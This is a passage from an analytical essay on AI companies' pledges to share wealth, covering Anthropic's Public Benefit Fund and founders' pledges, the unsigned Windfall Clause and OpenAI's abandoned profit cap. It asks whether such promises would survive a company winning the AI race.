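The Public Benefit Fund was the main new element. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to charities and payments to "specific populations" as possible uses, and gives job or income losses from AI as an example of a problem the fund might address. The fund's shares were worth about $74 billion in late November. They carry no votes, so here too the company has set aside money without giving up control.

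Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares that announcement with the filing eight days later. Until Anthropic's board approves another arrangement for the fund, the board decides who gets the money, and the shares can be sold or given away. Anthropic says it has dedicated roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. Only the 5% in the fund is new, because the rest consists of the founders' pledges and the staff scheme. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the scheme, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge.

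The fund could grow faster than the company. Each time the share price rises by 50% and stays there for most of six months, the board may add up to 2% more of the company. If the price rose a hundredfold and the board made every permitted addition, the fund would hold about a quarter of Anthropic. Similarly, richer firms owe a larger percentage under the Windfall Clause, but Anthropic's board can decline each addition, and the additions would be largest when the company least needed public goodwill.

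Only two pledges in the table are for fixed amounts, which growth can make cheap. The smaller one covers $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for placing young workers with charities, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Together these come to less than 0.03% of Anthropic's market value, so the pledge was cheap from the start. Nobody on the list has promised everyone a set income, the promise that the abundance argument supports best.

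The Foundation's holdings, the founders' pledges and Anthropic's fund currently add up to about $353 billion, which is too little to pay everyone the guaranteed income of $100,000 a year. Shared among 8 billion people, it would be a single payment of $44 each, equal to under four hours of that income.

### Whether anyone has signed the Windfall Clause

No AI company appears to have adopted the Windfall Clause. None of the plans above is equivalent to it, because none legally obliges a company to hand over a rising share of its profits. OpenAI's cap came closest and was stricter in one respect, since it would have sent all profit above the limit to the nonprofit, while the Clause's top rate is 50%.

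Signing would cost these companies nothing today, because the Clause asks for no payment until a company's yearly profits pass 0.1% of world output, a threshold of about $126 billion today. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, before costs, was $16.3 billion. I think the lack of signatures is weak evidence that the companies expect a windfall soon, because there are other reasons not to sign. Lawyers dislike open-ended obligations, new investors would ask for a discount, and a company can get much of the good publicity from a pledge it is free to change.

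### Promises made while money is short

Both companies are rich, but they still depend on other people's money. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft as part of the restructuring. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Each also has to keep up with the other, Google and several Chinese laboratories. When OpenAI dropped its cap, it needed capital and was negotiating with the people who had it. The abundance argument is about a winner that needs nothing from anyone, so it could be right even if every company breaks its promises before one wins.

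The encouraging evidence has the same weakness. Anthropic announced its fund a month before the largest public share sale in history, when it wanted the good opinion of investors, customers and governments. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, accused it of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control". Even if he is unfair about the motive, Anthropic had reasons to be generous that a winner would lack.

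The founders' pledge is the better test, because it combines a personal promise, a fortune that has already grown enormously, and a date after which the founders will be free to pay. If they have given away a large part of their shares by, say, 2030, that would be evidence that some people keep very expensive promises when nobody can compel them, though they would still have friends, staff and newspapers to answer to, as the *Golden Balls* contestants did. The pledge has no deadline, so if they haven't given by then, they could still say they haven't broken it.

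OpenAI gave up its profit cap when it needed investors, and becoming rich later wouldn't easily undo that. Suppose it wins the race and comes to be worth $30.9 trillion. It would no longer need investors, and its leaders might sincerely wish they had kept the cap. But about $22.6 trillion that the cap would have sent to the nonprofit would belong to Microsoft, employees and other shareholders, and OpenAI would have to persuade them to give it back.
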